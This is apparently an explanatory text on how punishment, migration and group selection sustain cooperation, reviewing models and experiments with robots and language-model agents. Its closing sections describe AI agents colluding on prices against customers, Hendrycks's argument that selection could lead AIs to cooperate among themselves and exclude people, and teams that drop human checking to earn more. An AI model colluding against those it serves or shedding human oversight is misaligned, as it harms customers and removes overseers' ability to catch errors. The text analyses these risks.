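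Stronger selection makes cooperation harder to start and much harder to overturn. If reproduction increases exponentially with payoff at an intensity of w = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over all ten groups with probability 1%, half as often as it would by chance, because it usually loses within its own group. A lone defector among cooperators takes over all ten with probability below one in 100 million. It often takes over its own group, but that group almost never displaces the other nine.

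Duplicating a firm's most productive team of AI agents and shutting down another team resembles splitting a group, because the copy has the same proportion of cooperators to defectors as the original.

### Punishment makes group competition easier

When cooperators punish defectors, between-group selection has a smaller within-group disadvantage to offset. Suppose every cooperator in the two original groups pays 1 token for each defector in its group to reduce that defector's total by 3. In the rich group, punishers end with 23 tokens and the defector with 22. In the poor group, the lone punisher ends with 2 and the defectors with 13. Across both groups, punishers average 18.8 tokens and defectors 14.8, a lead of 4 tokens instead of 0.8. The first term of the Price equation, which measures selection between groups, is still 1.8, but the second, which measures selection within them, shrinks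 from −1.6 to −0.8. After one defector moves from the poor group to the rich one, punishers are 0.6 tokens behind, compared with 5 without punishment.

Boyd and colleagues combined punishment with competition between groups in their 2003 model. When defections are rare, punishers do only slightly worse than other contributors, so small differences in success between groups are enough to keep punishers from declining. Without punishment, group competition would have to offset the full loss from contributing in every round.

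*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) summarizes simulations in which groups met in pairwise conflicts, and groups with more cooperators were more likely to win. Punishment and group conflict together could sustain cooperation where punishment alone could not. Cooperation increased when conflicts were more frequent and punishment was more severe, and it declined when punishers gave up more of their own payoff to punish. It was also harder to sustain if punishers gave up a fixed amount whether or not anyone defected, as members of a punishment fund do.

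Cooney replaced the simulations with partial differential equations that describe infinitely many, infinitely large groups. When a group's chance of winning depended on its share of cooperators, punishment had much the same effects as in the 2003 model. When it depended on the group's average payoff, some results differed. As punishment became more severe, the population's long-run payoff could fall at intermediate severity before rising again. If punishers lost more of their own payoff by punishing, their numbers could increase while the average payoff fell.

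The tokens that punishment destroys may explain part of this. If each punishment takes 6 tokens instead of 3, a group of five averages 10 tokens with no punishers, 8.4 with one and 9.6 with two. If groups compete on payoff, one or two punishers therefore put their group at a disadvantage, and punishers help their group only once there are at least three of them.

Cooney also added contributors that don't punish, known as second-order free-riders. In the two versions he simulated, the population did about as well as the equations for punishers and defectors alone had predicted, so the second-order free-riders didn't undo the benefit of combining punishment with group competition.

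Punishment can stabilise useless norms as well as useful ones, but competition between groups favours the useful ones. If a group also requires its members to throw away 5 tokens a round, it falls 5 tokens a round behind a group that only requires them to contribute. Cooney cites earlier research in which cultural group selection selects among norms that are already stable within groups. In that role, group selection does not have to sustain a strategy that loses within each group.

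### Random movement erases the differences

Migration weakens between-group selection if agents move regardless of which group is doing better. In the two original groups, swapping one cooperator from the rich group for one defector from the poor group leaves three cooperators in one and two in the other. Cooperators then average 15.6 tokens and defectors 24.4.

Larger communities lose their differences more gradually. Suppose cooperators make up 80% of one community and 20% of another of the same size. If a random tenth of each moves to the other every round, the gap shrinks by a fifth each round, falling from 60 percentage points to about 6 after ten rounds.

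Traulsen and Nowak included this effect by letting a new copy move to another group with probability λ. If a full group splits with probability q, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q

The new term is the number of migrants per split, and each additional migrant raises the required ratio by 1. With 100 groups of five, cooperation in the running example can withstand nearly five migrants per split. Cooperation can withstand more migration when groups split more often, because new groups form before migrants have made the old ones alike.

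In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived a similar condition for populations that replace all their agents every generation. When there are many groups and little migration, the last term is 2nλ instead of λ/q. With 100 groups of five agents and 1% of agents moving each generation, b/c has to exceed only 1.15. The condition has the same form for many other life cycles, as long as whole groups compete at random across the population.

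Punishment also protects a group against newcomers. Suppose a community of 100 agents contributes and punishes, and its members play in random groups of five. If ten defectors join and keep defecting, they average 20.9 tokens a round, compared with 27.5 for the punishers, so imitation across the whole community favours the existing norm. Punishers earn more than defectors as long as they make up over half of the community, so it can absorb almost 100 defectors at once and still recover, provided the newcomers can change their strategy.

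Without punishment, the same ten defectors would average 31.8 tokens and the contributors 27.8. Imitation would then spread the newcomers' behaviour, and a later exchange of members could spread it further.

### Movement towards successful groups

People tend to leave poor or violent societies for richer and safer ones. In 2009, Boyd and Richerson modelled how this migration could spread the norms that make a society attractive. The process works if immigrants adopt the norms of the society they join. A successful group then gains members without passing its norm to any other group, and the less successful group loses members.

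In the example with ten newcomers, a defector from a community where nobody contributes raises its payoff from 10 tokens to 20.9 by moving to the successful community. It gets about 27.5 if it then adopts the norm of contributing and punishing. Once all ten have adopted the norm, the successful community has 110 members, each earning 30, and the other has 90 members, each still earning 10. Further moves can increase the successful community's share of the population even though nobody who remains in the other has changed behaviour.

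In Boyd and Richerson's model, the long-run result depends on the balance between migration and local adaptation, the pressure within each group to keep its own variant. If local adaptation is strong enough to preserve differences between groups, the variants that attract migrants become the most common but never completely replace the others. Migration towards successful groups can therefore make a cooperation norm common but not universal.

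The speed of arrival matters because newcomers need time to adapt. If more than 100 defectors join the community of 100 punishers before any newcomers adapt, defectors earn more than punishers and the norm begins to break down. A large community of defectors can therefore overwhelm a small successful one if its members arrive together, though they could all adopt the norm if they arrived over many rounds.

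Defectors also earn more by moving to a community that doesn't punish them (31.8 tokens) than to one that does (20.9). If agents move towards higher payoffs, the most defectors may therefore end up in the communities least able to change their behaviour. In Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, for example, free-riders kept pursuing cooperators.

Exposure to a group may not be enough for an AI agent to adopt its norms. An agent that learns from its rewards or imitates its new partners can change by itself, but one with fixed instructions may keep defecting, however much it loses, until its operator rewrites those instructions or replaces it. The model's favourable result depends on one of these changes happening before too many more agents arrive.

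### When defectors punish too

The combination of punishment and group competition looks less reliable if defectors can also punish cooperators. Suppose every punisher in the two original groups pays 1 token to take 3 from each agent of the opposite type:

| Who punishes | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| Cooperators only | 18.8 | 14.8 |
| Defectors only | 15.6 | 18.0 |
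| Both | 14.0 | 13.2 |

Without punishment, cooperators are 0.8 tokens ahead of defectors. If only defectors punish, defectors come out ahead. If both sides punish, cooperators keep their 0.8-token lead, but everyone has fewer tokens.

Earlier researchers, including Rand and Nowak, had suggested without a formal model that group structure would favour the punishment of defectors. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) examined this suggestion in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*. Their simulations divided 500 agents at random into groups. Agents could cooperate or defect, and either type could punish the opposite type or nobody. After reproducing, the agents returned to a common pool and formed new groups. Groups that had grown larger contributed more agents to the pool and so had more influence on the next generation.

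A cooperator provided a benefit of 0.9, shared by its whole group, and gave up 0.1. When agents mixed after every generation, cooperation evolved up to the following limits:

| Punishment available at the start | Group size must be below |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| By cooperators and defectors | 9 |
| By defectors only | 7 |
| By cooperators only | 14 |

The two kinds of punishment cancelled each other out, as in the running example. Group structure also reduced the second-order problem. In one large, fully mixed population of punishers, contributors that didn't punish accumulated until defectors could invade. In the small groups, punishers coexisted with contributors that didn't punish, because groups with many defectors grew less and had little influence on the next generation.

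Keeping groups together for longer before mixing has opposite effects on cooperation with and without punishment. Without punishment, defectors have more time to take over every group they belong to. If cooperators can punish, a group that starts with enough punishers drives out its defectors and keeps growing. With Powers and colleagues' values, at least one third of a large group must be punishers for this to happen. By their formula, the threshold rises to about 58% if all the other members are defectors that punish cooperators. Fewer groups then start above the threshold, and cooperation lasts over a much narrower range of group sizes.

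This counts against claims that competition between groups will generally make punishment helpful. But each of the four strategies started with a quarter of the population, so punishing defectors didn't have to spread from small numbers. In the fully mixed population, they settled at about 40%, below the roughly 50% expected if punishing cooperators neither helped nor harmed them. With longer-lasting groups, their presence made no difference to the range of group sizes when punishment was milder (a loss to the target of less than 0.4, with punishers giving up 0.1).

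### Cooperation without group selection

A separate objection is that punishment can sustain cooperation without competition between groups. Krasnow and colleagues argue that researchers turned to cultural selection between groups partly because their models left out the direct benefit a punisher gets from reforming a defector. When models include that benefit, selection on individuals alone can favour punishment.

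Krasnow and colleagues allowed occasional punishment and let defectors reform. They also placed each agent in several temporary, partly overlapping groups. In a permanent group, a punisher finds defectors to reform only at the beginning, and afterwards its willingness to punish makes little difference to its payoff. When groups keep changing, a punisher keeps meeting defectors it can persuade to contribute, so selection has more opportunity to favour it.

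In Krasnow and colleagues' model, a punished agent contributed only when an agent that had punished it was present, and it learned nothing from watching others be punished. They deliberately left out reputation because it would have made cooperation easier to explain. Their simulations still produced cooperation in sizeable groups.

These simulations show that between-group selection isn't necessary for cooperation, but it could still help in other circumstances. The simulations also didn't allow agents to punish cooperators, which was the main obstacle to cooperation in the model by Powers and colleagues. Agents had to recognise whoever had punished them, which AI agents can't do if their partners are anonymous or change names.

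Krasnow and colleagues also doubt that real people behave like the moralists behind the "anything else" problem, who punish those who fail to punish. If punishment only recruits agents to contribute to something that benefits the punisher, there is less need for group competition to select useful norms over useless ones. This objection is weaker for artificial agents, since a designer can instruct them to enforce any rule and to punish agents that don't enforce it.

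### Group selection or kin selection

Many biologists would accept the calculations about competing groups but call the process kin selection. Kin selection favours helping because recipients tend to share the helper's trait through common ancestry. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. In the two-group example, relatedness corresponds to F, so the condition is 0.36 × 30 > 10. The left side is greater by 0.8 tokens, the same lead that the averages gave.

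Traulsen and Nowak doubted that the usual methods of kin selection could produce their result, since those methods rely on ideas of evolutionary stability that aren't decisive in finite populations. Lehmann and colleagues answered by deriving the same threshold with a version of kin selection theory for finite populations. They found that relatedness within groups in the model is always 1, the maximum, when groups split or exchange members, because these events are so rare that every group by then consists entirely of one agent's descendants.

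In their own model, where agents move and groups divide in every generation, relatedness is lower. For many groups and little migration it is approximately

R = 1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2λ)

With 100 groups of five and 1% migration, relatedness (R) is 0.88. More migration makes the groups more alike, which in kin-selection terms means lower relatedness. Copies of an AI agent are related in a similar sense if they inherit their strategy from one original.

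Lehmann and colleagues object to calling group selection a separate mechanism because doing so makes results that were already understood look new. Those who follow Price can answer that measuring selection at two levels is legitimate even if another method gives the same total. The choice of method doesn't change predictions of whether cooperation spreads in these models, but it may affect whether a researcher looks first at differences between groups or at why interacting agents share a strategy.

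Under either description, it matters who competes with whom. Lehmann and colleagues explain that helping evolves so readily in Traulsen and Nowak's model because whole groups compete across the entire population. If individuals compete with their neighbours instead, an agent that helps a related neighbour also strengthens a competitor of its other relatives. This can offset part of the benefit of helping, or all of it in some models where each generation completely replaces the last.

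The same can happen between groups. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models, including Traulsen and Nowak's, assume that every group competes equally with every other. Suppose instead that groups with four cooperators compete only with each other, and so do groups with one. Then a rich group can't grow at the expense of a poor one. Defectors still gain ground within each group, and cooperators decline to 41% of the population, as they did when the groups couldn't grow at all.

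## Experiments with competing groups of AI agents

Competition between groups favours cooperation most when members of a group share a strategy and whole groups compete with each other. In experiments with artificial agents, researchers can control both conditions directly, and roboticists did so long before language models could play these games.

### Teams of robots

An engineer who evolves a team of robots must choose whether the robots have identical or different control rules, and whether to copy the rules of the best individuals or those of the best teams. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) compared all four combinations in a simulated foraging task. The best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required, and they drew up guidelines for three types of task.

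*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes a similar experiment that illustrates the conflict. Ten robots pushed tokens towards a wall. A robot could move a small token alone and earned 1 point for it. A large token needed at least two robots and earned all ten robots 1 point each. Two robots that moved a large token therefore added 10 points to the team's total, compared with 2 points if each moved a small one. But each of the two got only 1 point for the large token, the same as the eight robots that hadn't helped.

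When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to work together to push them. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, when the arena held both large and small tokens, groups of unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones, while related robots pushed the large ones even though this lowered their own scores.

In a team of identical robots, all members follow the same rules, so assortment is as high as possible. Copying the best individual also copies the rules of all its teammates, so no set of rules can spread by exploiting teammates that follow different ones.

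### Learners with evolved motives

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) applied selection to what agents find rewarding. Each of their reinforcement learners had a policy network that chose its actions and learned from rewards. It also had a small reward network that added a bonus or penalty to those rewards, depending on how much each player had recently earned. For example, this network could give an agent a bonus whenever the others did well.

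Five agents at a time played one of two games. In Harvest, they collected apples, which grew back only where other apples were still nearby. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the field to clean up a polluted water source, which earned them nothing. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

The researchers always selected policy networks by the individual agent's earnings. In some versions, each agent also had its own reward network, selected in the same way. In another version, all five players in a game shared a reward network, and the researchers selected reward networks by the group's total earnings.

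| Reward networks | How groups formed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | About 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperative agents together | No better |
| One per agent | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Cooperative agents together | Very high in both games |
| One per group | At random | Equally high in both games |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The shared networks did about as well as a hand-designed motive from earlier work. The networks in the table responded to past earnings. Networks that responded to what the players expected to earn were less successful and less stable.

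Agents could fine each other in every version, so the option to punish wasn't enough by itself to produce cooperation. In Harvest, agents with their own reward networks fined each other more often than agents that shared one. Each fine removed 51 points from the group's total, so selection on that total would tend to favour motives that led to fewer fines.

This success depended on an unusual arrangement in which everyone in a game had the same reward network, so a selfish network could never exploit a generous one in the same group. In terms of the Price equation, selection on motives had no within-group component. A firm that runs a whole team of agents could arrange this, but users who each choose their own assistant could not. The agents also had exact information about what everyone earned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a standard case of group selection, because the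 policy networks kept changing partners. They compare the shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread through the success of groups even if the individuals who follow it do not prosper.

### Language models selected one at a time

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether cooperation could develop over generations of language-model agents when selection acted only on individuals. They used a donor game, in which one agent chooses how much to give another and the recipient gets twice that amount. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, alternating between giving and receiving. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could not repay a partner directly and could only build a reputation with others.

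Each agent wrote its own strategy before the game. Afterwards, the six agents with the most units survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models from 2024.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change, and GPT-4o became less generous. But only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above a threshold, which would be another case of bistability. Five runs are too few to establish this.

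Selection on individuals can favour generosity if donors give more to recipients who have been generous. In a standard model of reputation, refusing to help those with a bad record deters defectors if

q × b > c

where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. When each donation doubles in value, donors need to know the record more than half the time. As with peer punishment, agents that help everyone can become common by chance, which lets defectors back in.

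A group can avoid this if its members don't think worse of a donor for refusing to help a defector. This requires donors to know how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved, so Vallinder and Hughes showed them a chain of up to three past donations. When they cut the chain to one donation, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's small gains disappeared.

The evidence that selection caused the improvement is weaker. In six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, the survivors were more generous than the agents that were eliminated. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't isolate this bias in how the models rewrite strategies. The model that rewrote prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment may have had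 a similar bias.

In a second version, donors could also punish recipients by spending any number of units to take away twice as many. Claude groups ended up with more units on average than without this option, and Gemini groups with far fewer. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so Claude agents punished about four times. The threat of punishment may have been enough to improve the Claude groups' results, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain part of the difference.

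Each run contained a single community, so communities never competed. If users had copied whole communities, the three successful Claude groups could have replaced the two that failed. Selection between groups requires differences like these, which arise from small initial differences and then persist.

### Hundreds of users who copy each other

Willis and colleagues, whose example of a shared online service introduced the problem of AI assistants, ran a much larger experiment with 512 simulated users. Each user had an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Users chose the model and gave it either a Collective instruction, such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a Selfish one, such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested".

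Before the games, each language model described strategies in plain language and then translated them into computer code, which played the games in the models' place. Using code made it possible to simulate large groups for many generations, and a developer could inspect such strategies before using them. The models produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in all. Over 20 rounds of each game, the programs could respond to how many others had cooperated but not to who had.

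In each generation, every user's assistant played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looked at another random user and applied the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that user's model and instruction. The researchers scaled total payoffs from 0 to 1 and set the intensity of selection to 1, so even the least successful user copied the most successful one with a probability of at most 73%. Each user also had a 0.25% chance of switching models at random and the same chance of switching instructions. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations:

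| Game | Group size | Users with the Collective instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest. In this public goods game, where the multiplier is 2, welfare equals the share of decisions to contribute. Welfare of 65% in groups of four therefore means that assistants contributed 65% of the time, although only 40% of users had asked for a Collective strategy. In groups of 64, assistants almost never contributed.

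The assistants' 23% welfare in the collective-risk game is slightly worse than the 24% that a group of 64 would get if nobody contributed. At least half of the group had to contribute to avoid the disaster, and the total is lowest when the group falls one contributor short. In a group of four, welfare would be 14% if nobody contributed, so the 57% there reflects real cooperation. The total is highest when exactly half the group contributes. Collective strategies often contributed more than necessary, which helped the Selfish ones spread.

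The choice of model also affected welfare. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini strategies maintained good welfare even when every strategy was Selfish, while groups of Selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result. Yet in groups of 64, Selfish GPT strategies became the most common type, adopted by 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game.

### Was it group selection?

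Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four, at least in the public goods and common-pool games, to group selection. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of Collective assistants, and if such groups do very well, their members earn enough for others to copy them. With 40% Collective users, all of a Collective assistant's partners are also Collective in about 6% of games in groups of four, and practically never in groups of 64.

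But the groups formed at random and broke up after each game, and users copied individuals from the whole population, so no group survived, split or replaced another. Selection can still act on temporary groups, as it did in the simulations by Powers and colleagues, but chance alone produces only weak assortment. If assistants either always or never contributed, and each contribution were 1 unit, contributors in random groups of four would earn half a unit less per round than defectors. Groups that happened to contain many contributors would make up for only part of the loss.

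Two of the researchers' own checks also count against their explanation. They had argued that playing few games per generation preserves the luck of the draw on which group selection acts. When they raised the number from 4 to 16, however, the Collective share in the public goods game stayed at 40%, and welfare slipped only from 65% to 63%. They also varied the intensity of selection. In groups of four, the results were:

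| Intensity of selection | Collective users, public goods | Welfare, public goods | Collective users, common pool | Welfare, common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 12% | 94% |

Without selection, random switching would keep the Collective share at about 50%. So in the main public goods simulations, selection reduced the share even in small groups, and stronger selection reduced it further. The common-pool game fits the group-selection account better at low and moderate intensity, where the Collective share was above 50%. At high intensity, welfare was highest even though 87% of users had Selfish Gemini strategies, because in small groups these strategies harvested little enough to preserve the stock. A user's instruction therefore poorly predicts what the assistant does.

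A simpler explanation is that an individual loses less by cooperating in a small group. In the running example, the loss from contributing would rise from 4 tokens to 9.5 if the group had 64 members and the multiplier stayed the same. Willis and colleagues also kept the multiplier fixed, so the return on each unit contributed dropped from 0.5 to 0.03. In the common-pool game, an agent that harvests intensively takes an extra 12.5% of the stock in a group of four and 0.8% in a group of 64, so the damage it does is much less noticeable in the larger group.

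Small groups also make it easier to respond to defection. Gemini's Collective strategies for the public goods game most resembled a rule of contributing in the first round and then only if all three others had contributed in the previous round. With three such partners, an agent that always contributes earns 40 units over 20 rounds. One that never contributes earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 21.5 in total. Cooperation is then in the agent's own interest, even without selection between groups.

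In a group of 64, a rule that strict would end cooperation after a single mistake. If the others instead keep contributing as long as half of the group does, an agent that never contributes earns 59.4 units, while a contributor still earns 40. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies were more tolerant than Gemini's even in groups of four, so this explanation is also incomplete.

Further simulations could distinguish between the explanations. Raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would restore the return of 0.5, and forming new groups after every round would prevent assistants from responding to earlier defections by the same partners. The effect of group size is better supported than any of the explanations, since large groups had lower welfare in all three games at every intensity of selection tested. The games had no fines and no way to leave, so assistants could respond to a defector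 only by withholding their own cooperation, which also harmed the rest of the group.

### Repeated play and rivalry between teams

Reciprocity and group competition may also depend on each other. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that neither can reliably sustain cooperation alone. Their theory concerns people, who often cooperate with strangers they don't expect to meet again. One common explanation is that people evolved in small communities where they met repeatedly. Another is that cooperative groups defeated or displaced others.

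Repeated meetings support cooperation well in models where each agent either cooperates or defects. But people can usually give a little more or a little less, and a working paper by Efferson and colleagues reports that neither repeated meetings nor competition between groups reliably explains cooperation when actions vary in this way. Partners can then return a favour while holding something back. If two partners each return 90% of what they last received, a gift of 10 tokens shrinks to 3.5 after ten exchanges. In the models, a class of strategies called ambiguous reciprocity, which most earlier work had left out, undermines cooperation between partners who meet repeatedly.

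Efferson explained in a University of Zurich summary that repeated meetings give group members a reason to cooperate, but the resulting cooperation is fragile, and competition between groups stabilises it. The combined effect is called super-additive because it is greater than the sum of the two mechanisms' separate effects. In the models, the strategies that evolved often reciprocated cooperation within the group and were uncooperative towards outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment in Papua New Guinea.

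Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, adapted the idea for three small open-weight models. Six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, under three sets of rules:

- With repeated play only, all six played each other, and the prompt told each to get the highest personal score.
- With team rivalry only, there were two teams of three. Agents played only members of the other team and aimed for the highest team score.
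- With both, everyone played everyone else, including teammates, and aimed for the highest team and personal scores.

The prompts called the choices "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid suggesting which was cooperative. Agents wrote and revised a plan every five rounds. They ran five tournaments per model under each set of rules. The table shows how often agents cooperated over all rounds, with the rate for the first round of each match in brackets:

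| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most under the combined rules, while Cogito cooperated most under team rivalry alone. Tonini and Galke suspect that Cogito's behaviour was less strategic, because it did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

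These figures don't show that the effect was super-additive. Showing that would require a fourth condition with neither repeated play nor rivalry. Tonini and Galke tested only whether the two together produced more cooperation than either alone. For Qwen3, the effect would be super-additive only if agents cooperated more than 13% of the time in that fourth condition. The team-rivalry condition also let agents play the same rival for many rounds, so it didn't separate rivalry from repetition.

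The stated goals explain much of the increase. According to the prompt, two agents that cooperate get 3 points each, two that defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. Two teammates therefore add 6 points to their team's score if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that wants a high team score faces no dilemma with a teammate, because it should always cooperate. Only the combined rules included matches between teammates, and Tonini and Galke found that these matches accounted for most of the extra cooperation.

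The first-round results are more interesting because agents didn't yet know their opponent's identity or team. But two of an agent's five opponents were teammates under the combined rules, compared with none under team rivalry alone, so an agent that took this into account had more reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent. The confidence intervals for first-round cooperation also overlapped between conditions for all three models.

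The paper's description of the game gives a different set of payoffs, with −1 for a lone cooperator and 0 each if both defect. Cooperation between teammates is best for the team under either set, but the difference makes it harder to compare the agents' play with theory. More importantly, the tournament had a winning team but no selection, since nobody copied the winners or removed the losers. The agents therefore responded to a description of group competition rather than to its consequences. Agents could end any match early under all three sets of rules, so the comparison can't show how exit affected cooperation.

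### Groups of people who use AI

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models competition between groups in which the agents are people who use AI. People in the model learn a skill from the most skilled person available. Some ask AI for suggestions but do the work themselves. Others let AI do most of the work, which makes their results better on average but more alike, so groups produce fewer of the exceptional results that later learners could build on.

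In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the practice of relying on AI for most of the work spread when everyone could copy everyone else. In one simulation with 1,000 people in three groups, the practice of asking AI only for suggestions eventually spread to all groups when 85% of encounters were within a person's own group. Across a wider set of simulations, this happened reliably only when the share was above about 90%. Zhong and colleagues assumed AI's effects on learning rather than measuring them, so these thresholds can't be applied to real organisations. The result does agree with the models of migration, in which a practice that helps the group needs protection from one that benefits individuals sooner.

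### Sanctions, exit and group selection together

None of the experiments described here combines sanctions, exit and selection between groups:

| Experiment | Sanctions | Exit | What selection acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibel and colleagues | No | No | Individual robots or whole teams |
| Wang and colleagues | Fines | No | Actions by individual earnings, shared motives by group earnings |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Optional punishment | No | Individuals |
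| Willis and colleagues | No | No | Individuals in temporary groups |
| Tonini and Galke | No | Agents could end a match | Nothing |

The institution-choice game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran with language models combined punishment with a choice of group, but a group's success didn't determine which agents or strategies the researchers used next.

The effects of sanctions, exit and selection between groups can't be added up from separate experiments. Easy exit weakens fines, and a group that drives its defectors out may look successful partly because it has made its competitors worse. Testing every combination would require eight conditions, from none of the mechanisms to all three. Groups would have to last long enough for their differences to matter, and researchers would have to copy or replace whole groups according to their results. They would also need to keep the return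 on a contribution constant when they changed group size.

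## Which norms are stabilised, and who bears the cost

Suppose the five agents in the running example set prices for five competing shops. An agent contributes by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the others. The agents' payoffs are the same as before, so each gets 30 tokens if all five keep prices high and 10 if none does. But if customers lose 2.5 tokens for every token contributed, full cooperation makes the agents 100 tokens better off in total and the customers 125 worse off.

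A norm of keeping prices high can be stable even though customers lose by it, because their loss doesn't appear in any of the conditions for stability. Two agents that each take 3 tokens from a defector still deter it from cutting its price. If people copy the groups that earn the most, the norm will spread to other groups. Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Competition between groups removes norms that make a group poorer, but it doesn't remove norms that make a group richer at someone else's expense. Cooperation of this kind is collusion, in which agents help each other against people whom they are supposed to serve or whom the rules protect.

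### Parochial altruism

Groups can also gain by attacking each other. In *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled how generosity within a group and hostility towards other groups might evolve together. As *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes their model, altruists contribute to their own group's public goods at a personal cost, while parochial agents avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke costly conflicts with them. An agent can have either trait without the other.

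Hostility to other groups and contributing to one's own are each a disadvantage alone. Suppose hostility costs every member of a group 5 tokens in lost trade, and the winners of a fight take 10 tokens from each of the losers. Defectors who attack equally weak groups win half the time and average 5 tokens each, compared with 10 in peace. Members of a peaceful group of contributors get 30 tokens each, but any one of them would gain 4 by defecting. If the group with more contributors wins fights, however, hostile contributors who attack a group of defectors end up with 35 tokens each and leave the defectors with nothing. The ten agents then have a total of 175 tokens, compared with 200 before the fight.

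Defectors still do better than contributors within the winning group, so contribution has to spread by winning groups replacing losing ones. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* explains that in models of this type, groups without the advantageous traits disappear through conquest and assimilation. Choi and Bowles found that under conditions people likely experienced in the late Pleistocene and early Holocene, neither altruism nor parochialism would have lasted alone, but the two could have evolved jointly by promoting conflict. Their model doesn't establish that this happened. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace the general hypothesis to Darwin and describe it as a combination of "in-group love" and "out-group hate".

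In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers acts as a form of natural selection, and that the mechanisms that made people cooperative, including group selection, might lead AIs to cooperate with each other and leave people out.

Agents could leave people out without being hostile to them. Suppose each agent in one team of five earns 30 tokens, while each agent in another team spends 2 tokens on having a person check the team's work and earns 28. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.1, an operator comparing the two teams copies the unchecked one with probability 0.55. This bias is small, but it applies to every comparison. People can reverse it because they decide what counts as success. If the unchecked team's operator has to pay more than 2 tokens per agent for the harm its errors cause, the checked team spreads instead.

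### Do language models favour their own side?

Hendrycks's concern would be more pressing if AI agents already treated people as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether they do, using a method from social psychology for studying favouritism between arbitrary groups. They divided 64 language-model agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to distribute points between two others, where giving one more meant giving the other less.

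When the two recipients belonged to different groups, agents tended to choose options that favoured their own group. Their choices differed statistically significantly from those in trials where both recipients belonged to the same group. This was true for all three sets of options, which varied in how much the other group lost for each point gained. But the favouritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as entirely human.

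Wang and colleagues attribute the change to a norm of treating people well that the models learned in training. They warn that the bias can return when an agent doubts that the others are human. Such doubts would be common online, where an agent often can't tell whether a person or another agent sent a message.

The agents in that experiment gave up nothing by favouring their own group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found that this matters a great deal. Its societies usually had eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made separate decisions in which one condition changed at a time, such as whether it could see the group labels. In one version of the task, the agent had to give all ten points to the two recipients, while in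 the other it could keep points for itself.

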